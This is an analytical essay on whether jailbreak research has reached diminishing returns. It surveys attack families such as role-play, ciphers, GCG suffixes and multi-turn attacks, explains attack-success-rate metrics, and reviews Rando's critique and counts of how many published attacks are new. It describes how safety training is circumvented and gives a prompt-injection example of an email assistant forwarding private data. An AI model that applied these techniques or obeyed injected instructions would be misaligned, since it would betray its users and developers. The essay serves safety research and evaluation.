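# Has research on jailbreak attacks reached diminishing returns?

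## What a jailbreak paper does, and what it could return

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI chat model answer a request that its safety training taught it to refuse, such as one for help with fraud or instructions for making a drug. It rewords or disguises the request, or surrounds it with other conversation, to get an answer the model would not give if asked plainly. Users began trading such prompts on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Academic work followed in 2023, and researchers have since published hundreds of papers. Some people in the field now doubt that another paper will add much. Whether they are right depends on what a jailbreak paper does and what people could gain from it.

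### Safety training and refusal

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. The model absorbs grammar, facts, chemistry and programming, along with a good deal that its developers don't want it to pass on. They then fine-tune it, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes the common sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. Engineers train the model on a small, high-quality set of ideal answers. They then collect human comparisons between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model until its answers score well under the reward model.

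Safety training is the part of this fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse, or decline to help with, harmful requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, use the term "restricted behaviours" for whatever the training teaches a model to avoid. Most are harmful, such as writing misinformation or aiding a crime, but the term also covers leaking personal data.

Jailbreaks are possible because this kind of fine-tuning does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier. The attacker recovers an ability that the model's refusals had hidden, without adding any knowledge. Wei and colleagues contrast this with older research on adversarial examples, where the attacker tried to cause an error, such as making a model misread an image.

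Companies usually add other protections on top of safety training. They filter what users type and what the model produces, and they write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. A filter may stop a harmful answer that the training failed to prevent. So a paper that tests a downloaded model without these protections measures only the training, and its results may not apply to a commercial product.

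### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Wei and colleagues give a definition of a jailbreak attack that later work largely shares. Given a prompt P that asks for a restricted behaviour, the attacker submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic response to P. In their set-up, the attacker has only a chat window and cannot see the model's internal parameters (its weights) or edit the system prompt. Other papers give the attacker more access. Someone who can change the weights can train the refusals away, but NIST classifies that separately, as fine-tuning circumvention, because it alters the model rather than the input.

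People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, a term that the software developer Simon Willison coined in September 2022. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a long-running series of posts, explains that a prompt injection needs an application that joins its developer's trusted instructions to text from an untrusted source. For example, an email assistant might read a stranger's message that contains an order to forward the owner's sales figures. A jailbreak doesn't need this combination, because the attacker is the user, who tries to get past the refusals built into the model. In March 2024, judging the systems of the time, Willison thought the most common harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and he knew of no real crime that one had made possible. Prompt injection worried him far more, since an assistant may hold private data and act on it.

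The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection has never been quite settled. NIST's earlier edition put jailbreaking under prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short note of January 2024. The 2025 edition defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", meaning one that the system's main user carries out to get round restrictions on output. The categories still overlap, because NIST also describes an attacker who injects a jailbreak to override a system prompt. The weakness behind prompt injection has lasted too, since models still cannot dependably separate a developer's privileged text from a user's, and Willison (2026) reports work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on why. A paper on hijacked email assistants may therefore borrow its search methods from jailbreak research, but a successful attack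 shows an assistant obeying a stranger, which is a different finding from a model failing to refuse.

### The main attack families

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness, even if their wording differs. Role-play attacks ask the model to play a character who wouldn't refuse. Encoding and translation attacks put the request into a cipher, or into a language that safety training barely covered, so the model can still understand the request but doesn't refuse it. Wei and colleagues argue that role-play attacks work because the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse, which they call competing objectives. They attribute the success of encoding attacks to mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model can read kinds of text its safety training didn't cover.

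A search algorithm produces optimised suffixes by looking for text that, when added to the end of a request, makes a compliant answer more likely. The best-known algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs access to the model's weights, but NIST notes that suffixes found on openly available models can also work on closed ones. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) stresses how little these unintelligible strings resemble hand-written prompts, such as role-play prompts, in which a person can see the trick.

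In other attacks, an attacker model rewrites the request, the target model responds, a judge model scores the response, and the loop repeats without human help. Long-context attacks fill a long prompt with examples of a model complying, and *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that success rises with the number of examples. Multi-turn attacks spread the harmful aim over a conversation whose early turns can look innocent. *SoK* (2026), a systematisation of multi-turn attacks, models them as an attacker, a victim and a judge, and counts an attack as successful when the judge's score reaches a set threshold within a fixed number of turns.

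Several of these descriptions overlap, since an attacker model can write a role-play prompt as easily as a translated one. To handle this overlap, *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by how they search for their wording and by how that wording disguises the request. It distinguishes four kinds of search and five kinds of disguise, giving twenty combinations. An attack can therefore use a new combination without exposing any weakness that earlier attacks missed, and a count of published attacks will overstate the number of distinct ones.

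These attacks are all recent. Users wrote the early persona prompts and shared them online. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 and reported that it responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. In July 2023 Wei and colleagues offered a systematic explanation of jailbreaks, along with new attacks that succeeded on every prompt in a set of 32 taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming (testing in which people play the attacker to find faults). On 27 July Willison (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, drew attention to the paper that introduced GCG, whose researchers doubted that companies could ever fully patch the weakness. Later that year, papers described attacks that used translation into little-used languages, nested fiction and rewriting by another model. In 2024 researchers added long-context and multi-turn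 attacks and built shared tests, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench, so that results could be compared across papers.

Every family described above thus existed by the end of 2024, but it is less clear how well each still works. According to *Snare* (2026), attacks that hide a request through encoding quickly lose their effect once developers update their safety mechanisms, though this claim also supports the paper's decision to focus on suffixes. *TERM* (November 2026), a defence paper, still tests against cipher attacks, multilingual attacks, a persona prompt and GCG, all of which come from papers of 2023 and 2024. Perhaps no newer attack has displaced them. Defence researchers may also just be reusing a familiar list, which takes less work than assembling a new one and makes results easier to compare.

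### The usual shape of a paper, and its headline number

In most attack papers, researchers choose a list of harmful requests, run the attack on several models, grade the responses and report the share of requests on which the attack worked. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) did this for eight existing attacks at once. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions published with the GCG paper, and three models whose weights anyone can download (open-weight models), Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They also sent each request unaltered as a baseline, which matters because a weakly trained model fails without any attack. On Vicuna, their most lenient grader marked 30% of the unaltered requests as successes.

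A grader is the rule, classifier or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues used three, which together cover most current practice. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains no stock phrases of refusal. A fine-tuned classifier, trained on human judgements, assigns each response a risk score. The third grader is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions to score whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. These graders can score the same attack very differently.

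Earlier work often relied on people to judge responses. Wei and colleagues sorted outcomes into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases. They did not score the quality or accuracy of the on-topic responses because they were studying whether refusal had failed. Fang and colleagues instead automated the whole comparison, testing 30 published attacks on ten models with the AdvBench requests and using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the only grader.

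The headline number is the attack success rate, or ASR. In the form that Nguyen and colleagues describe as common, a request counts as broken if any one of up to K responses passes the grader:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{there is some } t \le K \text{ with } J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\big]$$

Here n is the number of requests, $q_i$ is the i-th request, and $y_{it}$ is the model's response to it on attempt t. The grader J returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of requests broken. K is the attempt budget, the maximum number of responses an attack may draw for each request. An attack may stop once a response succeeds, and a request counts as a failure if none of its K responses does.

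The formula measures a fraction of requests, but it is easy to misread as a fraction of responses. Suppose an attack makes ten attempts on each of 50 requests, and 25 of the 500 responses pass the grader. If those 25 responses cover 20 different requests, the ASR is 20/50, or 40%, although only 5% of the responses passed.

The budget alone can move the number a long way. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

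$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 independent attempts will succeed at least once about 60% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues warn that real attacks may depart from this illustration, since many adapt from one attempt to the next and some requests are harder than others. The example still shows why an attack success rate (ASR) means little unless the reader knows how many attempts were allowed and how success was graded.

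### Marginal, average and total return

People arguing about diminishing returns in jailbreak research easily confuse three quantities. Let R(n) be everything the field has learned, on some measure, after n papers. Then R(n) is the total return, R(n)/n is the average return per paper, and R(n) − R(n−1) is the marginal return, which is what the latest paper added. Returns diminish when the marginal return shrinks from one paper to the next.

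Suppose that the measure is the number of distinct weaknesses on record and that five papers appear one after another. The figures are invented.

| Paper | Marginal return (new weaknesses) | Total return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 23 | 4.6 |

The total rises with each paper while the marginal return falls, so a supporter of the field can truthfully say that knowledge keeps growing, and a critic that each paper matters less than the one before it. The average overstates what the latest paper contributed. After the fifth paper it is 4.6 weaknesses per paper, though that paper added only one. Someone deciding whether to write or fund a sixth paper needs to know the marginal return, the cost of producing the paper, and any harm that publishing it might cause.

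Returns can also diminish without running out. The fifth paper in the table still found a weakness, and it may have been worth writing if it took little work or the weakness was serious. The decline need not be smooth, either. A new type of model could give researchers new weaknesses to find, and the marginal return might then jump after years of falling.

### Five returns

The table counted weaknesses, but a jailbreak paper can return at least five different things, and each needs its own measure.

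A new kind of attack exposes a weakness that earlier attacks did not use. Rewording an old trick does not count, and on a strict reading, neither does a new combination of a known search method and a known way of disguising requests.

Higher success means a better ASR than earlier attacks achieved, and the comparison is informative only when the requests, target models, grader and attempt budget match. ASR cannot exceed 100%, so once Wei and colleagues had broken all 32 requests in their curated set, no later attack could score higher on those requests against the same models. Old attacks can have a lower ASR on newer models, which gives later papers room to improve. NIST similarly notes that an evaluation measures a model's vulnerabilities at one moment, and that new attacks or later changes to the model can overturn the result.

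A model that stops refusing may still give an answer that is vague, wrong or beside the point. Wei and colleagues observed that jailbroken responses often looked informative and accurate, but they called the observation anecdotal. A paper can provide evidence that jailbroken output is useful by showing that the answers would help someone carry out the harmful task.

A jailbreak paper can explain why safety training failed. Researchers usually look for the explanation by changing one part of an attack at a time and checking whether the attack still works, as Wei and colleagues did in 2023. The explanation is more useful if it also predicts failures nobody has tested, because then it applies beyond the attack that prompted it.

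A better defence is the most directly useful return for developers. They can train a safer model or a filter on an attack's examples, or use the examples to test whether an existing defence holds. Defence utility measures this return by how much safer a model becomes when its developers build the defence from those examples.

These returns can rise and fall separately because they depend on different things. The number of new kinds of attack left to find depends on how many basic weaknesses a model has and how many of them researchers have already found. An explanation requires only one attack that works reliably and someone willing to analyze it, so it can come long after the attack is no longer new. For example, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* studies GCG, a method then two years old, and examines what the suffixes do inside the model. A reviewer who looked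 only for a new attack family or a higher ASR would have found little in it.

Similarly, in October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tuned and scaled up general search techniques to test 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. Willison reports that they broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had claimed attack success rates near zero. The techniques were mostly familiar, but readers learned that those claims did not hold against an attacker who adapts.

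These returns are partly connected. If researchers stopped finding new weaknesses altogether, they would eventually run short of failures to explain. An effective defence makes high attack success harder to reach and makes a later attack that breaks it more informative. A falling return in one column is therefore some evidence about the others, though seldom enough to show whether they are falling too.

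## The argument for writing fewer jailbreak papers

*Do not write that jailbreak paper*, by Javier Rando, makes the most direct case against writing another attack paper. Rando was a researcher at ETH Zurich who had published attacks himself. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, ran the post on its blog in April 2025, but Rando mentions in that version that it had already been circulating for some time. Gwern's *‘adversarial examples’ directory*, a reading list in date order, places it among items from 2024.

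Rando compares the field to an ImageNet competition. For years, research groups competed to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled dataset, with slightly fewer errors than the previous winner. He thinks jailbreak researchers now compete for slightly higher attack success rates, and that nobody understands models much better as a result.

He argues that a jailbreak paper deserves publication if it exposes a new vulnerability, but that a better way of exploiting an old one is "not very interesting academically". Most recent papers, he says, only offer better ways of exploiting old vulnerabilities. He thinks showing that a slightly altered attack beats a patch adds very little, because patches leave the underlying weakness in place. He also argues that researchers who want safer models would probably achieve more by working on something else.

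Rando also describes what an acceptable paper would do. It should break a model or defence that someone claims is robust, using requests that the developer's policy forbids, because results on weaker targets probably won't transfer. It should not exploit known weaknesses, which rules out a new fictional scenario or a new cipher. He also welcomes work on new threat models (descriptions of what an attacker wants and can do), for instance in models that take images as well as text, or in agents that act on a user's behalf.

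### Old weaknesses and new ones

Rando compares jailbreaks to buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends a program more input than it has set aside memory for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory in a way that lets the attacker run their own code. A 1996 article, "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", explained the technique to a wide audience. According to *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, academics did not then write hundreds of papers on further buffer overflows. The contributions that mattered were new ways of exploiting the flaw, such as return-into-libc, in which the attacker reuses code already in memory, and new defences. These defences included stack canaries, which are known values placed in memory that the program checks for damage, and address randomisation, which makes memory locations hard for an attacker to guess.

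The comparison fits academic papers better than it fits the search for flaws in general. People went on finding individual buffer overflows for decades and reported them to the makers of the software, who fixed them. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published machine-learning defences, describes working this way in *Why I attack* (2024), an essay he wrote after the computer scientist Ben Zhao questioned whether he cared about improving security. In the early 2010s Carlini found about a hundred flaws in web applications and told the developers, but mostly didn't make the flaws public, because nobody would have learned much from any one of them. He published a paper on add-ons for the Chrome browser. More than half of those he and his adviser studied had flaws, and fixing them would not have stopped other programmers from making the same mistakes. So far Carlini's practice matches Rando's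 rule, since he wrote a paper about the class of flaw and reported single instances privately.

His reasons for attacking defences fit the rule less neatly. He argues that security has no single benchmark, and that the only attack that matters is the one designed to break a particular defence. On this view, a researcher who breaks a new defence with an old idea has learned something that no earlier paper could have established. Rando's tests allow for this, since he asks for attacks on systems that someone claims are robust. His example is a systematic bypass of Circuit Breakers, a defence that interferes with the model's internal processing when it begins to produce something harmful. The work of Nasr, Carlini and colleagues would pass for the same reason, but a familiar technique used on a model that nobody called robust would fail.

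Rando's argument therefore depends less on the distinction between new vulnerabilities and better exploits than it first seems to. His underlying question is whether a result would change what people believe about how models fail. Studies that explain an old attack can do that too, and he would presumably approve of them, though they don't clearly fit either of his two categories.

### What the survival of GCG shows

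Rando bases his claim that improved attacks add little on a single observation. He regards jailbreaks as tools for evaluating a model's safeguards, and notes that researchers still evaluate robustness with the original GCG rather than the slightly better versions that followed. If researchers don't use the newer attacks, perhaps the improvements aren't worth having.

The observation still held in 2026 for the defence paper *TERM*. But researchers have reasons to keep using an old attack regardless of how good its successors are. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) points to set-up details that differ between papers and often go unreported, such as the chat template (the fixed formatting around a user's message) and quantization (storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory). Anyone who wants a fair comparison with earlier work has to reproduce it under its exact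 conditions, which takes considerable effort. GCG already has years of published results, and reviewers recognise it. A researcher who chose a successor would have to justify the choice and probably rerun the older defences.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the successors add nothing, replacing GCG with one of them should leave the ranking of defences much the same. If habit keeps GCG in use, some defences that withstand it should fall to a stronger attack. The results of Nasr, Carlini and colleagues weakly favour the habit explanation, but they don't settle the matter, because those researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, which a general-purpose successor to GCG wouldn't do. GCG's continued use shows that few people found a successor worth the trouble of switching, which doesn't mean the successors are useless.

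### How many papers are incremental

Rando describes the typical paper as one that takes a method known to work on certain models, alters it slightly, and reports a 5% increase on the same models. He writes that these papers most often improve a role-play attack. Many readers of the literature will recognise this description, but he gives no count to support "most".

A count would also need a baseline. Suppose that 10 of 40 papers expose a new weakness in one year, and 10 of 200 do so in a later year. The share has fallen from 25% to 5%, so a randomly chosen paper is much less valuable, and advice to think twice before writing one is sensible. Yet researchers found as many new weaknesses in the later year as in the earlier one. Many similar papers can hide a steady supply of good ones, and only a direct measurement of novelty could distinguish this from a real decline in discoveries.

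Incentives may explain why researchers keep publishing similar papers. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the bar for novelty is lower for attacks than for defences. An attack paper can qualify by presenting a new method, breaking a system under conditions nobody had tested, or applying a known method to a new target, which includes every new model. Researchers also need only one successful case to show that an attack works, whereas the developer of a defence implicitly claims that it will hold against many attackers on many models without making the model less useful. A single counterexample can disprove that claim.

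Zhang supports this by counting the papers that reviews of AI security cite. In 16 systematisation papers (reviews that organise a mature area), Zhang classified 644 distinct papers as attacks and 518 as defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a further set of 21 surveys, Zhang could calculate a ratio for only 15, and the mean of those ratios was 2.15 attack papers per defence paper. Taking the mean of ratios gives more weight to surveys that cite mostly attacks, because a survey with five attacks per defence adds 5 to the sum, while one with five defences per attack adds only 0.2. Adding up the papers in the same 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, a smaller ratio of about 1.7 to 1.

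| Zhang's corpus | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 systematisation papers, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| 15 surveys with a ratio, pooled | 627 | 374 | 1.68 |
| 4 surveys on language models, pooled | 156 | 86 | 1.81 |

The language-model row is the closest to jailbreaks and also the least stable. Two of its four surveys appeared in 2026 and review jailbreaking specifically. One cites 25 attacks and 31 defences, and the other cites 41 attacks and 8 defences. They cover nearly the same literature, so the ratio depends heavily on which papers each survey includes. Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews show how reviewers curate a field and do not directly measure its output.

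The balance between attack and defence papers varies by venue. Zhang counted 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers from security conferences, but 332 and 297 from AI conferences. At ICLR, the ratio of attacks to defences was 0.95. Rando was addressing people who submit to the main machine-learning conferences, where Zhang found little imbalance. The data are also weakest for the years that matter most here, because academic jailbreak research only began in 2023. Reviews take time to write and publish, so they under-represent recent work, and Zhang warns against reading anything into the apparent drop after 2022.

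Zhang does not ask for fewer attack papers. The paper takes seriously the objection that a field should concentrate on attacks until it understands how its systems fail, since early defences may be aimed at the wrong threats. Zhang replies that in areas such as adversarial examples, researchers have spent years studying the threats, and another attack may now be worth less than a stronger protection. Zhang doesn't list jailbreaks among these areas, but Rando would. They disagree about how much researchers still have to learn about jailbreak threats.

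### Beating a patch

Developers block a specific attack, and someone gets through again with a small change. Rando compares this to a game of whack-a-mole. The second success is no surprise, because everybody already knows that blocking one attack leaves the vulnerability in place.

If a reader gives an outcome a probability p in advance, observing it conveys −log₂ p bits of information, so less expected outcomes convey more. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that a small variation will beat the patch. A paper showing that it does conveys 0.07 bits, while a paper showing that the patch held would convey 4.3 bits. On average the reader can expect about 0.29 bits from the experiment, compared with 1 bit from an experiment whose result is a coin toss. The 95% is only an illustration, but the calculation makes Rando's point precise and shows that it depends on how confidently readers can predict the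 result. If developers get better at fixing the general weakness, readers should become less sure of the outcome, and the same experiment becomes more worth running.

Rando's own example from computer security supports this qualification. Return-into-libc, which he counts among the contributions that mattered, became important because it got round a fix that stopped programs from running code placed on the stack, the region of memory that early buffer overflows exploited. That fix was general, so beating it took a new idea, whereas rewording a prompt may be enough to beat a narrow filter that blocks one known prompt. Companies seldom explain which sort of fix they have made, and sometimes researchers can find out only by trying the reworded prompt.

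According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. If so, a single jailbreak has practical value even when it teaches the field nothing. But that value goes to the company and its users, and a private report serves them at least as well as a conference paper. Carlini's essay also implies that the easier a flaw is to patch, the stronger the case for giving the developer time to fix it before making it public.

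A patch can also mislead the developer who writes it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends giving developers a description of the general failure and the safety property it affects, but keeping the exact test prompts protected. One reason is that developers who see the prompts may tune their systems to them without making the systems more robust in general. This is close to Rando's worry, and it suggests that a paper that explains why a patch failed is much more useful than one that only records the failure.

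### Where the effort could go instead

Rando advises researchers to avoid working on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason, since such work has "a small probability of taking you somewhere meaningful". He suggests they look instead to an agenda by Anwar and colleagues, which lists hundreds of open problems in making language models behave as intended. Blue41, a security group at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that the usual focus on clever prompts may be misplaced because malicious users tend to take the easiest route.

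This is the hardest of Rando's claims to check, because it compares papers that exist with papers that people might have written. A graduate student can test a jailbreak with little more than access to a chat model. Zhang observes that academics are well placed to show that a system can be attacked, but that securing it often takes engineering inside the company that runs it. So a student who gives up a jailbreak paper may not be able to write the better paper Rando has in mind.

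Switching to defences would not guarantee useful results either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences that Carlini co-wrote, describes an earlier version of the same imbalance in research on misclassified images. Attack research had flourished while defence research had progressed slowly, but Carlini and his co-authors were more troubled that other researchers soon showed most of the proposed defences had been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. Replacing weak attack papers with weak defence papers would achieve little. Rando himself asks defence researchers to hold their work to a high standard.

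One objection Rando reports from colleagues is that people are bad at judging the impact of their own work in advance and tend to believe that theirs is the paper worth writing, so reviewers should share the responsibility. He agrees, but answers that a post like his still helps people reflect, and that talking to outside colleagues early can steer a project somewhere better. His reply is reasonable, but the point he concedes weakens his advice in practice. If authors overrate their own ideas, most will conclude that they have the very good reason he requires.

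The other objection was that incremental work draws people into the field and builds shared knowledge that may eventually lead to breakthroughs. Rando largely accepts this too, but adds that newcomers should, where possible, explore problems on which their work would make more difference. Neither side offers evidence about how people who later did important work got started. A jailbreak is plausibly a good first project, since success is easy to see and the student learns how models respond to pressure, but the student can get these benefits without publishing the result at a main conference.

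### Problems that resist measurement

A third objection was that the field might be making progress, since systems are getting harder to break in practice. Rando agrees that they are harder to break, but he attributes most of the gain to the complexity of closed commercial systems, which have many components that outsiders cannot see. He also says that every system has still been broken in some way. He makes the argument at greater length in a paper with three others, including Carlini.

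That paper is Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, which first appeared in February 2025. A later version, *Position* (2025), has the blunter subtitle *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Its authors compare research on language models with an older problem in image recognition. An attacker takes an image x with the correct label y and adds a small change δ, which must stay within a budget ε. The attack succeeds if

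$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y.$$

Here f is the classifier, and the norm on the left measures the size of the change. When p is infinity, for example, the norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. Anyone can check whether both conditions hold. The problem was always a simplification of real attacks, but researchers could agree on the goal, and after a decade they still had no reliable solution.

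Jailbreaks are harder to study than adversarial examples for classifiers. An attacker can submit any text over any number of turns, so there is no perturbation budget to enforce. Harm has no equivalent of a classifier's correct label, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. An attacker could even break a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions and assemble the answers, without the model ever producing a response that looks harmful by itself. Developers of closed systems also update them often, so researchers may be unable to repeat last year's test on the same target.

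Rando and colleagues argue that if the field cannot make progress on small, well-defined problems, it has little hope with the large, vague one. They are answering the reply that these difficulties are a sign of maturity, because researchers have left toy problems behind and taken on real security. Researchers could have defined a toy version of the jailbreak, for instance by limiting attackers to a fixed-length prefix, but mostly chose not to.

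Returns from jailbreak research could be falling because researchers have found most of the weaknesses, in which case they should stop looking. Returns could also be low because nobody can measure whether a new attack or defence is better than the last, in which case plenty may be left to find and researchers need better-posed questions. Rando's post mostly reads like the first diagnosis, since it emphasises known vulnerabilities and endless variations, while the companion paper supports the second.

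The companion paper also sharpens his answer on progress by separating average-case from worst-case robustness. A model that resists 999 of 1,000 attacks does very well on average but offers little protection if the thousandth works every time and its discoverer shares it. The paper argues that newer models have improved on average but barely in the worst case, though poor evaluation makes even this hard to establish. Xander Davies, whose team has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix attacks, describes the same confusion in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. Posts on Twitter make models look easy to break, some company papers make it look very hard, and academic reports give no clear answer. Evidence on deployed systems has improved since, and some of it is less bleak than the companion paper.

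*Position*, which Rando co-wrote, ends with a more permissive rule than the one in his post. It accepts two good reasons for this kind of research, studying real security vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding, and asks authors to declare which one applies so that reviewers can judge the paper accordingly. A paper on real security may tackle a badly defined problem if the potential harm is clear and immediate, while one on scientific understanding should isolate a question precise enough to answer. A new role-play prompt that gains five percentage points on an old model would be hard to justify on either ground, since it reveals no danger that developers had overlooked and tests no precise hypothesis about why the attack worked.

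## How many new attacks are new

Rando gave no count to support his impression that most recent jailbreak papers exploit known weaknesses. Any such count needs a rule for what makes an attack new, and the rules in use differ so much that the same attack can be new under one rule and old under another.

### Four ways to be new

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines three useful terms. A primitive is a single technique, such as encoding a request. A composite combines two or more primitives. A variant is a composite with every detail specified, down to the format of the text. Researchers run and score variants.

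Rewording an attack produces a new variant, and combining attacks produces a new composite, even if each part is years old. A new primitive is a larger step, but it may still belong to an old family. A new cipher, for example, exploits the same weakness as earlier ciphers. An attack starts a new family only if it works for a reason nobody has recorded.

An attack can also be new because of its target. A trick that once made a chatbot write something harmful might later make an AI agent delete a file. The weakness may be the same, but the developer needs to limit what the agent can do, because a filter on harmful text won't stop the deletion.

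Researchers can easily create new attacks by combining existing ones. Thirty basic techniques yield 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so researchers could publish new combinations for years without inventing another technique. Combined attacks are also common. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), annotators gave most conversations more than one technique label. Role-play appeared 331 times as part of a combined attack, whereas the technique most often used alone was used that way 51 times. Fang and colleagues likewise observe that researchers often present new attacks as light variations on a prompt or program.

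Defenders can instead judge novelty by what they have already seen. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) treats a jailbreak as novel if its type is missing from a detector's training data. The researchers train a detector on four of five types, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each type has been left out once. Under this rule, the same attack can be new to one company's filter but not to another's.

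### Claims of novelty in 932 papers

The largest count is in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks. It draws on 932 papers, dated from early 2023 to April 2026, in the *LLM Security Database*, a public catalogue run by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems.

For each paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was instructed to list every specific, named attack that works through a model's input while the model is in use, leaving out defences, attacks on training data and umbrella terms. It also marked each attack as novel if the paper introduced it, and as not novel if the paper only cited, tested or built on it.

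Gemini found 6,366 mentions of attacks in 863 papers and no qualifying mentions in the other 69. Iyer and colleagues then merged different names for the same attack, leaving 2,521 distinct groups. They checked for conflicting claims between papers, such as two papers presenting the same attack as their own. They reviewed 76 doubtful cases by hand and corrected 33.

The novelty rate they report is

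$$\text{novelty rate} = \frac{\text{mentions in which a paper claims the attack as its own}}{\text{all mentions of attacks, old and new}}.$$

The table gives their counts for each half-year. The last column divides the claims by the number of papers.

| Period | Papers | Mentions | Claimed as new | Novelty rate | New claims per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 3 | 21 | 11 | 52.4% | 3.7 |
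| Late 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| Early 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| Late 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| Early 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| Late 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| Early 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

The first row can be ignored because it is based on only three papers. In the rows after it, the rate fell from 26.9% to 14.7% within a year. That decline ended before 2025, and the rate rose in every later period. Iyer and colleagues describe it as settling at about 18%, which is also the rate for the whole collection.

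Even that decline overstates how much invention has slowed, because the denominator includes every older attack that a paper mentions. A paper that introduces one attack and compares it with three others has a rate of 25%. If it compares the attack with nine others, the rate drops to 10%, though the paper still introduces one attack. In late 2023 the average paper mentioned 6.0 attacks and claimed 1.6 of them as new. A year later it mentioned 8.1 and claimed 1.2. The drop in claims per paper accounts for about half of the fall in the rate, and the growing number of older attacks accounts for the rest.

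Older attacks lower the novelty rate most among methods for generating attacks, such as GCG. Iyer and colleagues count these methods separately from the attacks themselves and find a novelty rate of only 11.0%, against 21.9% for jailbreaks. They conclude that work on these methods has moved from discovery to refinement. That is plausible, but GCG appears in 376 papers and AutoDAN, another early method, in 259, so the two supply at least 635 of the category's 2,465 mentions, mostly as points of comparison. Without them the rate would be nearer 15%, which is still the lowest of any category.

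The same 376 papers use 29 names for GCG and 11 for AutoDAN, so counting attacks by name would count GCG 29 times. Inconsistent naming also makes it harder for researchers to find out whether an idea is already published, and Iyer and colleagues think researchers often rediscover attacks with slight variations.

### A shift in targets

The most striking change in the collection is in what attackers want. Iyer and colleagues sort attacks by target. Safety bypass succeeds when the model produces harmful text, while system and tool hijacking succeeds when the model carries out an action, such as running code or calling a tool. The other two targets are stealing information and disrupting a service, for instance by making a model generate so much text that its owner runs up a large bill.

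Safety bypass fell from 92% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while hijacking grew from 5% to 16%. The number of attacks grew for all four targets, so researchers were still developing jailbreaks but adding other attacks faster.

This shift toward new targets probably accounts for some of the recent rise in the novelty rate, from 14.7% to 20.4%. The categories outside jailbreaking have higher rates: 31.4% for prompt injection, 34.3% for service disruption and 39.6% for information disclosure. As papers in these categories become more common, the overall rate should rise even if jailbreak papers become no more inventive.

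### What the count can bear

A paper's claim that its attack is new is weak evidence that the attack exposes a new weakness. Authors have good reason to claim novelty, and Iyer and colleagues could catch a false claim only when something else in the collection contradicted it, so they call their figure of 1,133 novel groups an upper bound.

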